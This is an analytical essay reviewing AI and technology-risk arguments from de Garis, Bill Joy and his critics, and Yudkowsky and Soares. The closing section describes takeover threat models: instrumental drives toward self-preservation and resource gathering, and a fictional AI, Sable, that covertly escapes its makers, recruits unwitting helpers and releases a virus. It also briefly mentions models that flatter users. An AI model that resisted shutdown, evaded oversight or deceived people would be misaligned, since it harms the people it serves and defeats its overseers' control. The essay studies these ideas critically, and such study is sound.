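De Garis rejected the cyborg solution for a different reason. In the full draft of *The Artilect War* (2001), he argued that merging with machines would prevent conflict only if all of humanity changed at the same speed. He expected many people to refuse, and to fear their altered neighbours as much as any machine. He also thought the human part of a cyborg would hardly count, because a few cubic centimetres of advanced circuitry in the skull would do so much more processing than the brain around it that the result would be a machine "in human disguise". That conclusion depends on his estimate of what a computer could do.

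### De Garis's numbers

De Garis called his imagined machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He published *The Artilect War* in 2005 and set out his calculation most plainly in a 2008 conference paper with the same title. The paper begins with the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections to others, for a total of about 10¹⁵ connections. If each connection carries at most 10 bits a second, the brain processes at most about 10¹⁶ bits a second.

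To estimate the machine's computing power, he extrapolated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He estimated that by about 2020 a computer would store one bit on a single atom. A handheld object contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and each could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

| | Parts | Bits per second for each part | Total bits per second |
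|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10¹⁶ |
| Handheld artilect | 10²⁴ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹, which de Garis rounds up to 10⁴⁰ |
| Artilect the size of an asteroid | Not stated | Not stated | 10⁵² |

On these figures, the handheld machine is 10²⁴ times faster than a brain, and the asteroid is 10³⁶ times faster. De Garis gives different estimates elsewhere. His essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* puts the largest ratio at 10³⁹, a thousand times higher. He told Vice, in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, that a grain of sand could outdo the brain by "a factor of a billion or something".

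The predicted date was wrong, as ordinary computer memory still uses vastly more than one atom for each bit. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but in a laboratory near absolute zero. Heat is a more basic problem. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a handheld device that erased 10³⁹ bits a second would give off about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than fifteen times all the sunlight that reaches the earth. De Garis knew that conventional circuits on this scale would explode, and relied on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. However, the known reversible designs save energy largely by running slowly, which is hard to combine with switching every femtosecond.

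### From computing power to dominance

Even if the physics worked, the numbers would measure processing speed, not intelligence. De Garis himself writes in the 2008 paper that the top supercomputers were close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second but far from intelligent by human standards. If two systems of nearly equal capacity can differ so much in intelligence, the ratio of their capacities does not show how much more intelligent one is. So his claim that artilects could be trillions of trillions of times smarter than people has no clear meaning.

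In the 2001 draft, de Garis replies to colleagues who had accused him of this leap. He is open to the view, which he attributes to the physicist Roger Penrose, that a conscious, intelligent machine needs more than computation. But he argues that building one is possible, because molecules assemble into an intelligent being every time a baby develops. He expects molecule-sized robots to explore the brain and reveal how it works, and engineers to copy the principles.

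A baby is good evidence that matter can be arranged to produce human intelligence, but it is no evidence about far greater intelligence, which has no natural example. The reply also makes the forecast depend on progress in understanding the brain rather than on chip density. Chip density had followed a steady curve for decades, but nobody had a comparable curve for understanding the brain.

AI has since advanced by a route de Garis did not foresee. Developers trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, using conventional chips and without first working out how the brain thinks. More computing power has been central to their success, so critics who treated it as a side issue were also wrong. But ability has not grown in proportion to computing power. Each further improvement has typically required several times as much of it for training, and better data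 and methods have mattered as well. De Garis was also too cautious about timing, since in 2001 he expected it to take at least fifty years for researchers to begin making real achievements in building artificial brains.

De Garis argues from intelligence to dominance by comparing people with mosquitoes. Artilects might see humans as pests, or care nothing about them, and could then easily wipe them out. He claims only that nobody could be sure they would not. One of his correspondents answered that a machine cannot fire missiles unless somebody gives it the means. De Garis replied that a clever enough machine could get weapons by bribing people, for instance with a cure for cancer. That is possible, but only if the machine wanted weapons and somebody with access to them took the bribe. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, the roboticist Malcolm (2000) was surprised that so many well-educated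 people took such ideas seriously, and set out to explain why the ideas were silly.

De Garis had a stronger reason for thinking artilects unpredictable. He built neural circuits by "evolutionary engineering", in which a computer mutates a design, tests the result, keeps the versions that score best and repeats. The engineer ends up with a working circuit but doesn't know how it works. De Garis called Asimov's Three Laws naive because nobody can write a law into a machine that nobody designed in detail. Developers now train neural networks by a different method, but they still cannot reliably predict a network's behaviour by inspecting it. This part of his argument has held up better than his arithmetic. It supports caution about powerful systems, but gives no reason to expect extermination in particular.

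### A war between people

In the war of de Garis's title, people kill each other over whether to build artilects, and most of the deaths may occur before any artilect has harmed anyone.

The Cosmists want to build artilects because they believe humanity's destiny is to create the next form of intelligence. The most fanatical of them consider one artilect worth a trillion trillion human beings. The Terrans want to forbid artilects because they see no other way to be certain that the machines will not exterminate humanity. The Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains, and the Terrans count them as enemies too. De Garis said that he was publicly a Terran, since he was raising the alarm, and privately a Cosmist. When readers called him a hypocrite for continuing his research, he admitted to being torn, but said that building godlike machines was a lifetime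 dream and a religion to him. His answer is some evidence for one premise of a machine-dominance scenario, that people will fail to stop in time, because he feared billions of deaths and still would not give up the work.

In de Garis's 2001 version, household robots improve each year until their owners grow uneasy. A serious accident, such as a poisoning by a domestic robot or a failure of military robots, leads to a worldwide ban. The Cosmists go underground, establish a colony among the asteroids and secretly develop both artilects and a superior weapon. The Terrans find out, and the war follows. De Garis asked readers of this version to treat the later stages as speculation. In the 2008 version, the Terrans seize a world government and begin purging Cosmists and Cyborgs, who have prepared for it.

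De Garis bases his predicted death toll on a graph of major wars, which shows 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He extends the line to billions late in this century. Three wars are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when he picked them for their size, and no war in the more than eighty years since 1945 has continued the line. The graph also shows only how many people die when a great war happens, not how likely one is. A full nuclear exchange could already kill on the scale he fears, so the figure is not absurd, but his claim that this dispute would cause such a war is doubtful.

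De Garis bases his claim that the dispute will be bitter on a show of hands. At the end of his lectures he asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and the audience usually split somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent either way. But people who attend a lecture on artificial brains are not a representative sample of humanity, and their votes do not show that they would kill over the question. De Garis also did not expect the even split to last. In the 2001 draft he predicts that fear will bring most people, and eventually every government, round to the Terran side. The war would then set nearly the whole world against a small group of fugitives, who could threaten billions only if they actually had the superior weapon.

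De Garis compares the quarrel to the one between capitalism and communism, which he says dominated twentieth-century politics. The comparison weakens his prediction of war, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly and signed treaties limiting their arsenals, even though each thought the other a mortal danger and had the weapons to destroy it. Smaller wars in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere did kill millions. According to his publisher in 1997, Warwick wanted an anti-proliferation treaty for intelligent machines. De Garis discusses a ban, but mainly as something the Cosmists will evade.

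In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), the programmer Finney compared an early version of de Garis's scenario with a more peaceful one by Moravec, in which AI systems settle in space and leave the earth alone, at least for some time. De Garis thought it plausible that artilects would go away, but he did not believe that Terran leaders would take the risk. He assumed they would accept no risk from artilects, even though the war they would start to avoid it might kill billions. A leader who cared about human survival would have good reason to prefer inspections, a treaty or a delay to war.

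The objection that troubled de Garis most was about timing. A reader pointed out that if machines went from the first signs of intelligence to far beyond human ability within a few years, people would have no time to form camps, let alone armies. De Garis agreed that there would be no artilect war in that case, but he expected the climb to take decades and thought the public would need five to ten years to react. His prediction therefore depends on progress fast enough to terrify people but slow enough for them to organise. By 2026 people were publicly arguing about whether anyone should build superintelligence, but no government had gone to war over it.

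## Bill Joy's 2000 essay: dependence, competition and self-replication

In April 2000 Bill Joy argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the technology magazine Wired, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could lead to human extinction. Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, which he had helped to found, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system.

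Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he sat in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or merge with them, and Searle answered that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which presents the merger as a utopia. Joy became convinced that Kurzweil was understating the danger.

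Joy took two of his three arguments from other people. A passage in Kurzweil's book persuaded him that people could become too dependent on machines to overrule them. From the roboticist Hans Moravec he took the idea that machines could outcompete people for the things they need to live. Joy himself added that the new technologies, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. A flaw in one of these arguments doesn't refute the others, and most replies to Joy address only one or two.

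### Dependence, and who wrote about it

The passage in Kurzweil's book supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people, so machines do all the work. People either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of the machines.

In the passage, if the machines decide, nobody can guess how they will behave, and humanity is at their mercy. People let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". The passage does not claim that people would hand over power on purpose or that machines would seize it. Butler's professor had reasoned similarly about dependence, and researchers developed a fuller theory of such a drift in 2025.

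If people keep control of the machines, an ordinary person may still run their own car or computer, but a tiny elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a more humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A soft-hearted elite would look after people, give them wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who became dissatisfied, and these people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

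Kurzweil's readers learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski wrote this passage. Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people and wounded many others with bombs over seventeen years. The passage comes from his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, he sent the manifesto to two newspapers in 1995 and threatened to intensify the killings unless they printed it. His family recognised his style of argument and contacted the police.

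Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he could have been the next target. But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it. He recognised in it the familiar problem of unintended consequences. Overusing antibiotics had bred resistant bacteria, and spraying DDT against malarial mosquitoes had bred resistant mosquitoes. Joy wrote that changes to a system with many interacting parts have effects that are hard to predict, especially when the parts include people.

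Joy was right to separate the argument from its author, but the argument has gaps. It includes only total machine control and total human control, but people can let machines run an electricity grid and still decide who pays for it. It also assumes that nobody can check a decision that nobody can make unaided. Patients who could not perform an operation can still find out how many of a surgeon's patients survive. The remark about suicide applies to turning everything off at once, a choice people seldom face. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The failure showed how dependent people had become, but most of the affected organisations were working again within days.

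Kaczynski's argument about the elite, which resembles the junta scenario, has fewer gaps. Rulers have always needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, who can strike, desert or rebel. A ruler whose machines did all this work would have much less to fear from the population. But he goes too far in concluding that people without useful work would be a burden that the elite must remove or sedate. Governments already support millions of retired people, partly because they vote and partly because others care about them. The danger in his scenario depends on whether people could keep their political rights once their labour had lost its value.

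### Moravec's market

Joy found support for Kaczynski in Moravec's book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Moravec begins with South America's marsupials, which lived apart from North America's placental mammals until the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents. He writes that the northern animals, which had slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

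In a completely free market, Moravec argues, superior robots would do the same to people. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. But Moravec adds that no real market is completely free. Governments collect taxes, and could use the money to support people "in high style" on the work of robots, perhaps for a long time. He thought that people's main job in this century would be to keep the robot industries cooperative by passing laws that required them to be "nice". According to Joy, Moravec still expected robots to succeed humans eventually.

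The comparison with marsupials is weaker than Moravec suggested. More than a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, and palaeontologists now think that the large pouched predators of South America were dying out before their northern competitors arrived. His economic argument does not depend on the comparison, but economists have a standard reply to it.

### Why a job might not pay for food

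The reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specialises in the work for which it gives up least, even if one of them is better at everything. *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* warns of nearly 100 per cent unemployment once machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people. Under comparative advantage, people who are worse at everything can still find something worth doing, so this does not follow. However, the principle doesn't set a minimum for what they earn.

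An example with invented numbers shows why. In an hour, a robot can make 100 circuit boards or mend 10 coats, and a person can make one circuit board or mend one coat. The robot's owner gives up 10 circuit boards for every coat it mends, while a person gives up only one. The owner therefore does better to keep the robot on circuit boards and pay a person to mend coats, as long as the person charges less per coat than 10 circuit boards are worth.

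Suppose the robot costs $10 an hour to run and can mend a coat for $1. Nobody will then pay a person who takes an hour to mend a coat more than $1 an hour. Ten hours of work bring in $10, which is enough to live on if a day's food costs $5. Now suppose robot industries multiply and make land and energy ten times as expensive, while robots that build robots make the hardware cheaper.

| | Before | After |
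|---|---|---|
| Robot hardware, per hour | $9 | $2 |
| Land and energy for the robot, per hour | $1 | $10 |
| Total cost of a robot, per hour | $10 | $12 |
| Highest wage for a person, per hour | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Pay for ten hours | $10 | $12 |
| Food for a day | $5 | $50 |

The person still has a job, and the wage has gone up by a fifth, but ten hours' pay now buys less than a quarter of a day's food. The example assumes that the price of food depends entirely on the cost of land and energy. Food might stay cheap if machines could also grow it on far less land. A person who owned farmland could live well on the rent without working.

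Something like this happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plough in 1950, but on most farms its work no longer paid for its feed. Unlike horses, however, people can own land and vote to tax the machines that replace them.

Moravec's tax would easily close the gap in the example. If there were 100 robots for every person, all working round the clock, their work would be worth $28,800 a day per person, and a tax of about 0.13 per cent would raise the missing $38. The difficulty is political, as in Kaczynski's passage about the elite. People who contributed almost nothing to production would have to make the owners of the robots, or the robots themselves, keep paying the tax.

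Moravec headed his passage "The Short Run (Early 2000s)", but that date was wrong, since most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs and can buy food with their wages. The closest parallel to his mechanism so far is competition for electricity in parts of the United States, where demand from data centres has helped to push up household bills, though the effect is small and people own the data centres.

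### Machines that copy themselves

Joy's own argument was that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines would all be able to self-replicate, so that one could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large installations. Joy believed that the new technologies would require none of these, so that knowledge alone would let a small group or a single person cause mass destruction. He remarked that people were lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

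Joy's most extreme example came from Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s. Drexler had warned that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and turn all living things to dust within days, a danger that people in the field called "gray goo". A rough calculation shows where that timescale could come from. A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, and all living matter, without its water, weighs roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms. A replicator as heavy as a bacterium would therefore need to multiply to about 10³⁰ copies to match that mass, which takes about 100 doublings. At one doubling an hour, this would take just over four days.

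Real bacteria can double even faster, every twenty minutes in a warm laboratory broth, but lack of food has kept them from consuming the world. John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, based their reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), on limits of this kind. They argue that nothing replicates in isolation. A replicator needs materials, energy and a suitable environment, and a virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. They cite the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, who said that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled surroundings. People can also change the environment, as they did with sanitary codes against epidemics. Brown and Duguid also describe a tropical seaweed that was spreading from aquariums along the coasts of France and California. People, unlike the native seaweeds, could organise against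 it, and California had eradicated it by 2006.

Joy's critics have been right about nanotechnology so far. In 2000, Joy thought it quite likely that "assemblers", machines that build almost anything from molecules, would arrive within twenty years, but nobody has built one. Drexler himself later argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators.

Joy's case is stronger for engineered organisms. In 2002 researchers in New York State made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA ordered by mail. They had a laboratory and years of training, so knowledge alone was not enough, but they did not need a government programme or a sample of the virus. DNA suppliers are a material limit of the kind Brown and Duguid describe, and many, though not all, now screen their orders. The COVID-19 pandemic, whatever its origin, supports parts of both arguments.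 Humanity was never close to extinction, and societies organised and had vaccines within a year, but millions of people had died by then.

Joy expected replication in a computer network to be a nuisance and feared only replication in the physical world. Today, an operator can start a thousand copies of an AI model within minutes, while no robot can build another from raw materials. Each copy needs specialised chips and electricity, which their owner can withdraw. Brown and Duguid made the same point about computer viruses, arguing that users can always disconnect, but these safeguards work only if the owner knows what the machine is running.

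### Relinquishment

Joy rejected two ways of living with these technologies. The first was to escape into space, but he argued that most people would stay behind and that the danger might follow those who left. The second was Drexler's proposal for a defensive shield of nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the living world. Joy replied that such a shield could malfunction and attack the life it was meant to protect.

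Joy proposed relinquishment: people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous, and limit their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" to do so. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Joy admitted that relinquishment would be harder this time because companies were developing the new technologies for commercial markets. Inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. Scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take and expose colleagues who broke it.

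Joy never says exactly which research should stop. He welcomes genetically engineered rice with added vitamin A and expects cures for many diseases, so he does not want to abandon whole fields. But he gives no test for telling the dangerous research from the rest, and without one, inspectors could not determine what counts as a violation.

### The charge of determinism

Brown and Duguid's broader complaint is that Joy looks at technology and leaves out society. They first made it within weeks of his essay, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), and expanded it a year later. They accuse him of "endism", the habit of announcing that a new technology will end something, such as the book, the city, the office or, in Joy's essay, humanity. They attribute this habit to technological determinism, the belief that technology fixes social outcomes, so that anyone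 can predict the future from technical trends. Enthusiasts and pessimists share this belief and differ only over whether they like the result.

They also say the mistake happens when a futurist sees the first step on a path and then counts "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the steps in between were trivial. Joy does this when he writes that, once an intelligent robot exists, a robot species is only a small step away.

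Nuclear power is Brown and Duguid's main test case. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat and light every home, that a reactor the size of a typewriter could drive a car, and that families would travel by nuclear rocket. He wrote that the remaining difficulties were "difficulties of detail". According to Brown and Duguid, experts in 1974 still expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, when it actually had about 100. Official forecasts of the early 1970s were closer to 1,000, still ten times too many. Cost, accidents, protest, regulation and the interests of rival fuel industries had all limited nuclear power's growth, and Langer's prediction included none of them.

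Their second case is the "electronic cottage", the idea that the Internet would free workers from the office and let them set up on their own, as many people expected. According to American labour statistics, the number of self-employed people outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, as the Internet spread. It was the first fall in any five-year period since 1960.

The nuclear example has held up, since the United States has slightly fewer reactors now than in 2001. The office example is less clear-cut, because large numbers of people did start working from home, but not until a pandemic forced them to in 2020, and most of them remained employees. Technology made the change possible, but its timing and form had other causes, as Brown and Duguid would have predicted.

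Their example of genetically modified crops, a technology they said public opposition had stopped, has held up less well. They quoted one supporter who had pronounced food biotechnology dead. Farmers now plant more than four times as much land with these crops as they did in 2000. Opposition kept most of the crops out of European fields but did not stop farmers in the Americas from planting them.

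This case exposes a weakness in the charge of determinism. Social forces can speed a technology up as well as slow it down. Brown and Duguid mention that some countries adopted nuclear power because their neighbours had, but their reply to Joy deals mostly with the forces that slow technology down. Kaczynski's passage and Moravec's market both describe forces that speed it up: people delegate to machines because it benefits them, and firms buy robots because their rivals do. A critic has to show that the slowing forces are stronger, and the answer differs from one technology to another. For example, opponents can fight a nuclear plant for years at a planning inquiry, while a chatbot needs planning permission only for the data centre that runs it.

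Joy is not a consistent determinist. He writes that people are entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but he also says they can still change course and proposes a treaty system with inspections. Brown and Duguid leave out the inspections and describe his remedy as principled individuals refusing to do dangerous work. They credit him for the warning, though, and write that a prophecy of doom can prove false because people heard it and acted. That is true of some prophecies, but it also means that the absence of a disaster is poor evidence about whether the warning was needed.

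### Always around the corner

Brown and Duguid's most confident claims were about AI. In 2001 they wrote that the world was still waiting for natural language processing and strong artificial intelligence, which were forever "just around the next corner". They said that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language, common sense, learning ability or social skills of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a 2000 conference on humanoid robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five.

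Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that Raj Reddy, who founded the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, said none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. He did not think society was willing to invest billions in them. Gelernter, Kaczynski's victim, said no computer would think until it could reproduce the whole range of the mind, including emotions and dreams. In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos rejected Joy's remedy of relinquishment because he thought it arrogant to suppose that human logic could foresee the effects of our acts. He also denied that faster chips would make machines smarter. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), Kurzweil called this short-sighted and replied that machines were already getting smarter. He too rejected relinquishment, but he shared Joy's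 concern about self-replication.

The sceptics were wrong about language, since language models now do much that no five-year-old can. Brown and Duguid also wrote that artificial life would remain a metaphor until it managed, among other things, to enter a debate, and an IBM program debated a human champion in public in 2019. Reddy was wrong about funding, since companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. Joy's hardware forecast has held up better. He expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A fast personal computer then performed about a billion calculations a second, and a single specialised AI chip now performs about a million billion, although its calculations are less precise. The increase came from silicon chips rather than the molecular electronics Joy expected.

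Other parts of the sceptics' claim are still true. Robots remain far behind a five-year-old in everyday physical skills, and a child learns a language from far fewer words than an AI model needs. In Searle's sense, "strong AI" means a machine that really has a mind, and nobody knows how to test for that. But Kaczynski's and Moravec's arguments require only machines that make better decisions or cheaper goods than people do, whether or not those machines understand anything.

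The critics' remark was a fair description of the record in 2001, when researchers had been promising human-level machines for decades. But the critics were wrong to treat the missed dates as evidence that such machines were impossible or very remote. The machines could arrive thirty years later than predicted and still appear within the critics' lifetimes.

### Bringsjord on the logic

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics and in a later article that the future may be dark, but that nobody can know this from Joy's arguments about robots. He called Kaczynski's passage fallacious. He also identified a large assumption that Joy shares with Moravec, that a person is ultimately a piece of software that could run in one body or another. Bringsjord asked whether his readers would really agree to be downloaded into a machine.

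This objection seriously weakens Kurzweil's hope of surviving as a robot and Joy's fear that people might replace themselves in this way. It does not affect the arguments about dependence and competition, because a company can replace its clerks with a program without transferring anyone's mind into it.

Bringsjord also argued that if human thought were computation, the world's best researchers should have reproduced it after some number of years. They had started in 1950, and fifty years later they had not built a machine that could converse as well as a sharp toddler, so he concluded that human thought is something more than computation. He said that his case against Joy did not rest on this argument, and he acknowledged that the argument does not specify how many years should be enough. The toddler example no longer supports his conclusion, because machines can now converse that well.

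Bringsjord wanted to replace Joy's fear with a fear of what some people might do with robots. Kaczynski had described the same danger in his account of the elite, so the two are closer on this point than Bringsjord's verdict suggests. Bringsjord proposed governing the robots themselves with rules in formal logic, so that engineers could prove in advance that every action was permissible. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, likewise thought that building ethical behaviour into machines was more realistic than relinquishment. *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* objects that an intelligent machine must learn its picture of the world from experience, and that what it learns may override rules written in logic. It also complains that Bringsjord raised the practical problems, such as unemployment, only to dismiss Joy. The point about learning still holds,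 since today's AI models learn from data and their developers cannot give them unbreakable rules.

### More on the cost of giving up

Max More wrote the angriest reply to Joy's proposal of relinquishment. More is a philosopher and a founder of Extropy Institute, which promoted transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human biological limits. His *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000) calls relinquishment unworkable and unethical.

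More's ethical case begins with the people the technologies could help. He writes that billions suffer from disease, hunger and ageing, and that implants were already restoring hearing and sight. He compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and could lose everything if they don't. Joy's bet looks attractive only because he leaves out what people would lose by giving up the technologies. Later events support More here. Genetic engineering has since produced vaccines against COVID-19 and, in 2023, the first approved gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. A broad halt in 2000 would have prevented or delayed both, though Joy's proposal is too vague to tell whether he would have exempted them.

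More goes further and says that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because mere survival matters less to him than knowledge and progress. He may accept that risk for himself, but anyone who develops a technology on this principle also imposes the risk on people who don't share his view.

More's practical argument was that six billion people would never agree to stop. Careful countries would give up the technology and careless ones would keep it, so partial relinquishment would disarm the responsible countries. He wanted open societies to move faster and work on defences, and people to absorb the new machines into their bodies and organisations. He accepted only what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, such as designing nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient. But if every country considers itself responsible, More's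 advice leads them all to speed up, which is the arms race that Joy feared.

Max More put the chance of global relinquishment at practically zero and cited the spread of nuclear weapons as proof. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them within about a decade, and more than sixty years later only nine do. International inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stocks of chemical weapons had been destroyed, although Syria had used such weapons after joining the treaty banning them. Joy's favourite example, the ban on biological weapons, is the weakest of the three. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. The treaty had no inspectors, and talks on adding some collapsed in 2001.

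Scientists have sometimes held back from dangerous research without a treaty. In December 2024 a group of them, including some who had worked towards creating "mirror" bacteria, urged that nobody make them. The molecules of such bacteria would be reversed copies of natural ones, and the bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists could name exactly what they wanted to stop, and nobody was yet making money from it. People who want to halt AI work cannot name their target so exactly, and AI already has millions of paying users. But the most powerful AI systems need large data centres full of specialised chips, and inspectors could find those far more easily than the small laboratories Joy had in mind.

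## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: takeover by a superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) predict that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, which governments would enforce by tracking every large data centre. Joy also wanted people to give up dangerous research, but never specified which. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, in 2000, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book became a New York Times bestseller.

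The reasoning is older than the book. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources unless its designers took steps to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a longer case in *Superintelligence* (2014), adding that a system could combine any level of intelligence with more or less any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the argument for readers with no technical background, and with much less doubt than Bostrom. Kraus recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that MIRI's co-founder announced on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

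### The argument in order

Yudkowsky and Soares, like de Garis, start from the fact that people cannot write a rule into a machine they did not design in detail. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more in a neural network until its output scores well. Different goals could lead to the same good scores, so the makers cannot be sure which goal they have produced.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar gave them energy, and their descendants now manufacture sweeteners with no calories. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a short review that developers, unlike evolution, can invent test situations, look for warning signs inside the network and retrain a model that misbehaves. Carlsmith added in a later essay on the book that developers may not need to give a system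 human values, because a system with strange tastes could still be safe if it reliably turned down chances to seize power.

Present AI models offer some evidence for each side. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an exasperated review in The Argument, models answer "what's 2+2?" correctly every time, yet companies have struggled to stop them from flattering users, and some models have discouraged suicidal people from seeking help. The reviewer, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, was unsure both before and after reading the book whether anyone could shape an AI system's wants well enough to keep people alive. More tests of this kind may not settle the question, because a system that behaves well while it is too weak to take over may not do so once it is strong enough.

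The second step is that nearly any goal makes survival and resources useful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual instrumental goals as self-preservation, gaining resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's present goals. Bostrom's well-known example is a machine that turns the earth and everyone on it into paper clips. People die in such stories because they are in the way. A system might use the oxygen for something else, produce more waste heat than people can survive, or kill the only species that could build a rival.

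The online *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also claims that people are hardly ever the most efficient means to anything, and that an AI system is unlikely to care about them "even a small amount". The second claim matters because a superintelligence with the whole solar system to exploit could spare one planet and lose little, so even slight concern for people might save them. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, and it is hard to see what justifies confidence that none of this would make a model care about people at least slightly.

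Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that a superintelligence would win any conflict. They compare it to a modern army, which would easily beat one from the 1800s, and to humanity, which dominates every other animal. The reviewer in The Argument agrees with them here but prefers to compare humanity to a five-year-old who tries to trap a parent and does not know enough to see why the trap will fail. These comparisons leave out the point of Warwick's example about dropping a genius into the Thames. A modern army already has weapons made by an industrial economy, and a parent has bigger hands as well as more experience, but a program in a data centre would first have to acquire weapons and hands.

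The last step in the argument is that developers get only one try. The authors compare the task to a space mission, and Adler's review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. On Earth, engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Martian landing, and they cannot repair a craft that is already falling. Similarly, developers can only test systems that are still too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to take over is the real attempt, and the authors think nobody would survive a failure.

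### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI model trained by a company called Galvanic. Sable escapes its makers' control without their noticing and acquires money, computers and unwitting human helpers. Later it releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, so that people turn to AI for cures and give it more power. Eventually Sable no longer needs people and remakes the world without them.

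Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one example of what could happen and do not claim that it will. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* treats it the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that a superintelligence would have many ways to win, most of which no human would think of. They compare this to chess, where a beginner facing a far stronger opponent can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move.

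Confidence about chess comes from a long record of games under fixed rules, but there is no record of conflicts between people and superintelligences. The real world also has hidden information, delays and accidents, which make skill less decisive than it is in chess. The comparison does justify concluding that a flaw in Sable's plan does not show that every plan would fail. But it also means that no objection to the details can count against the book's argument.

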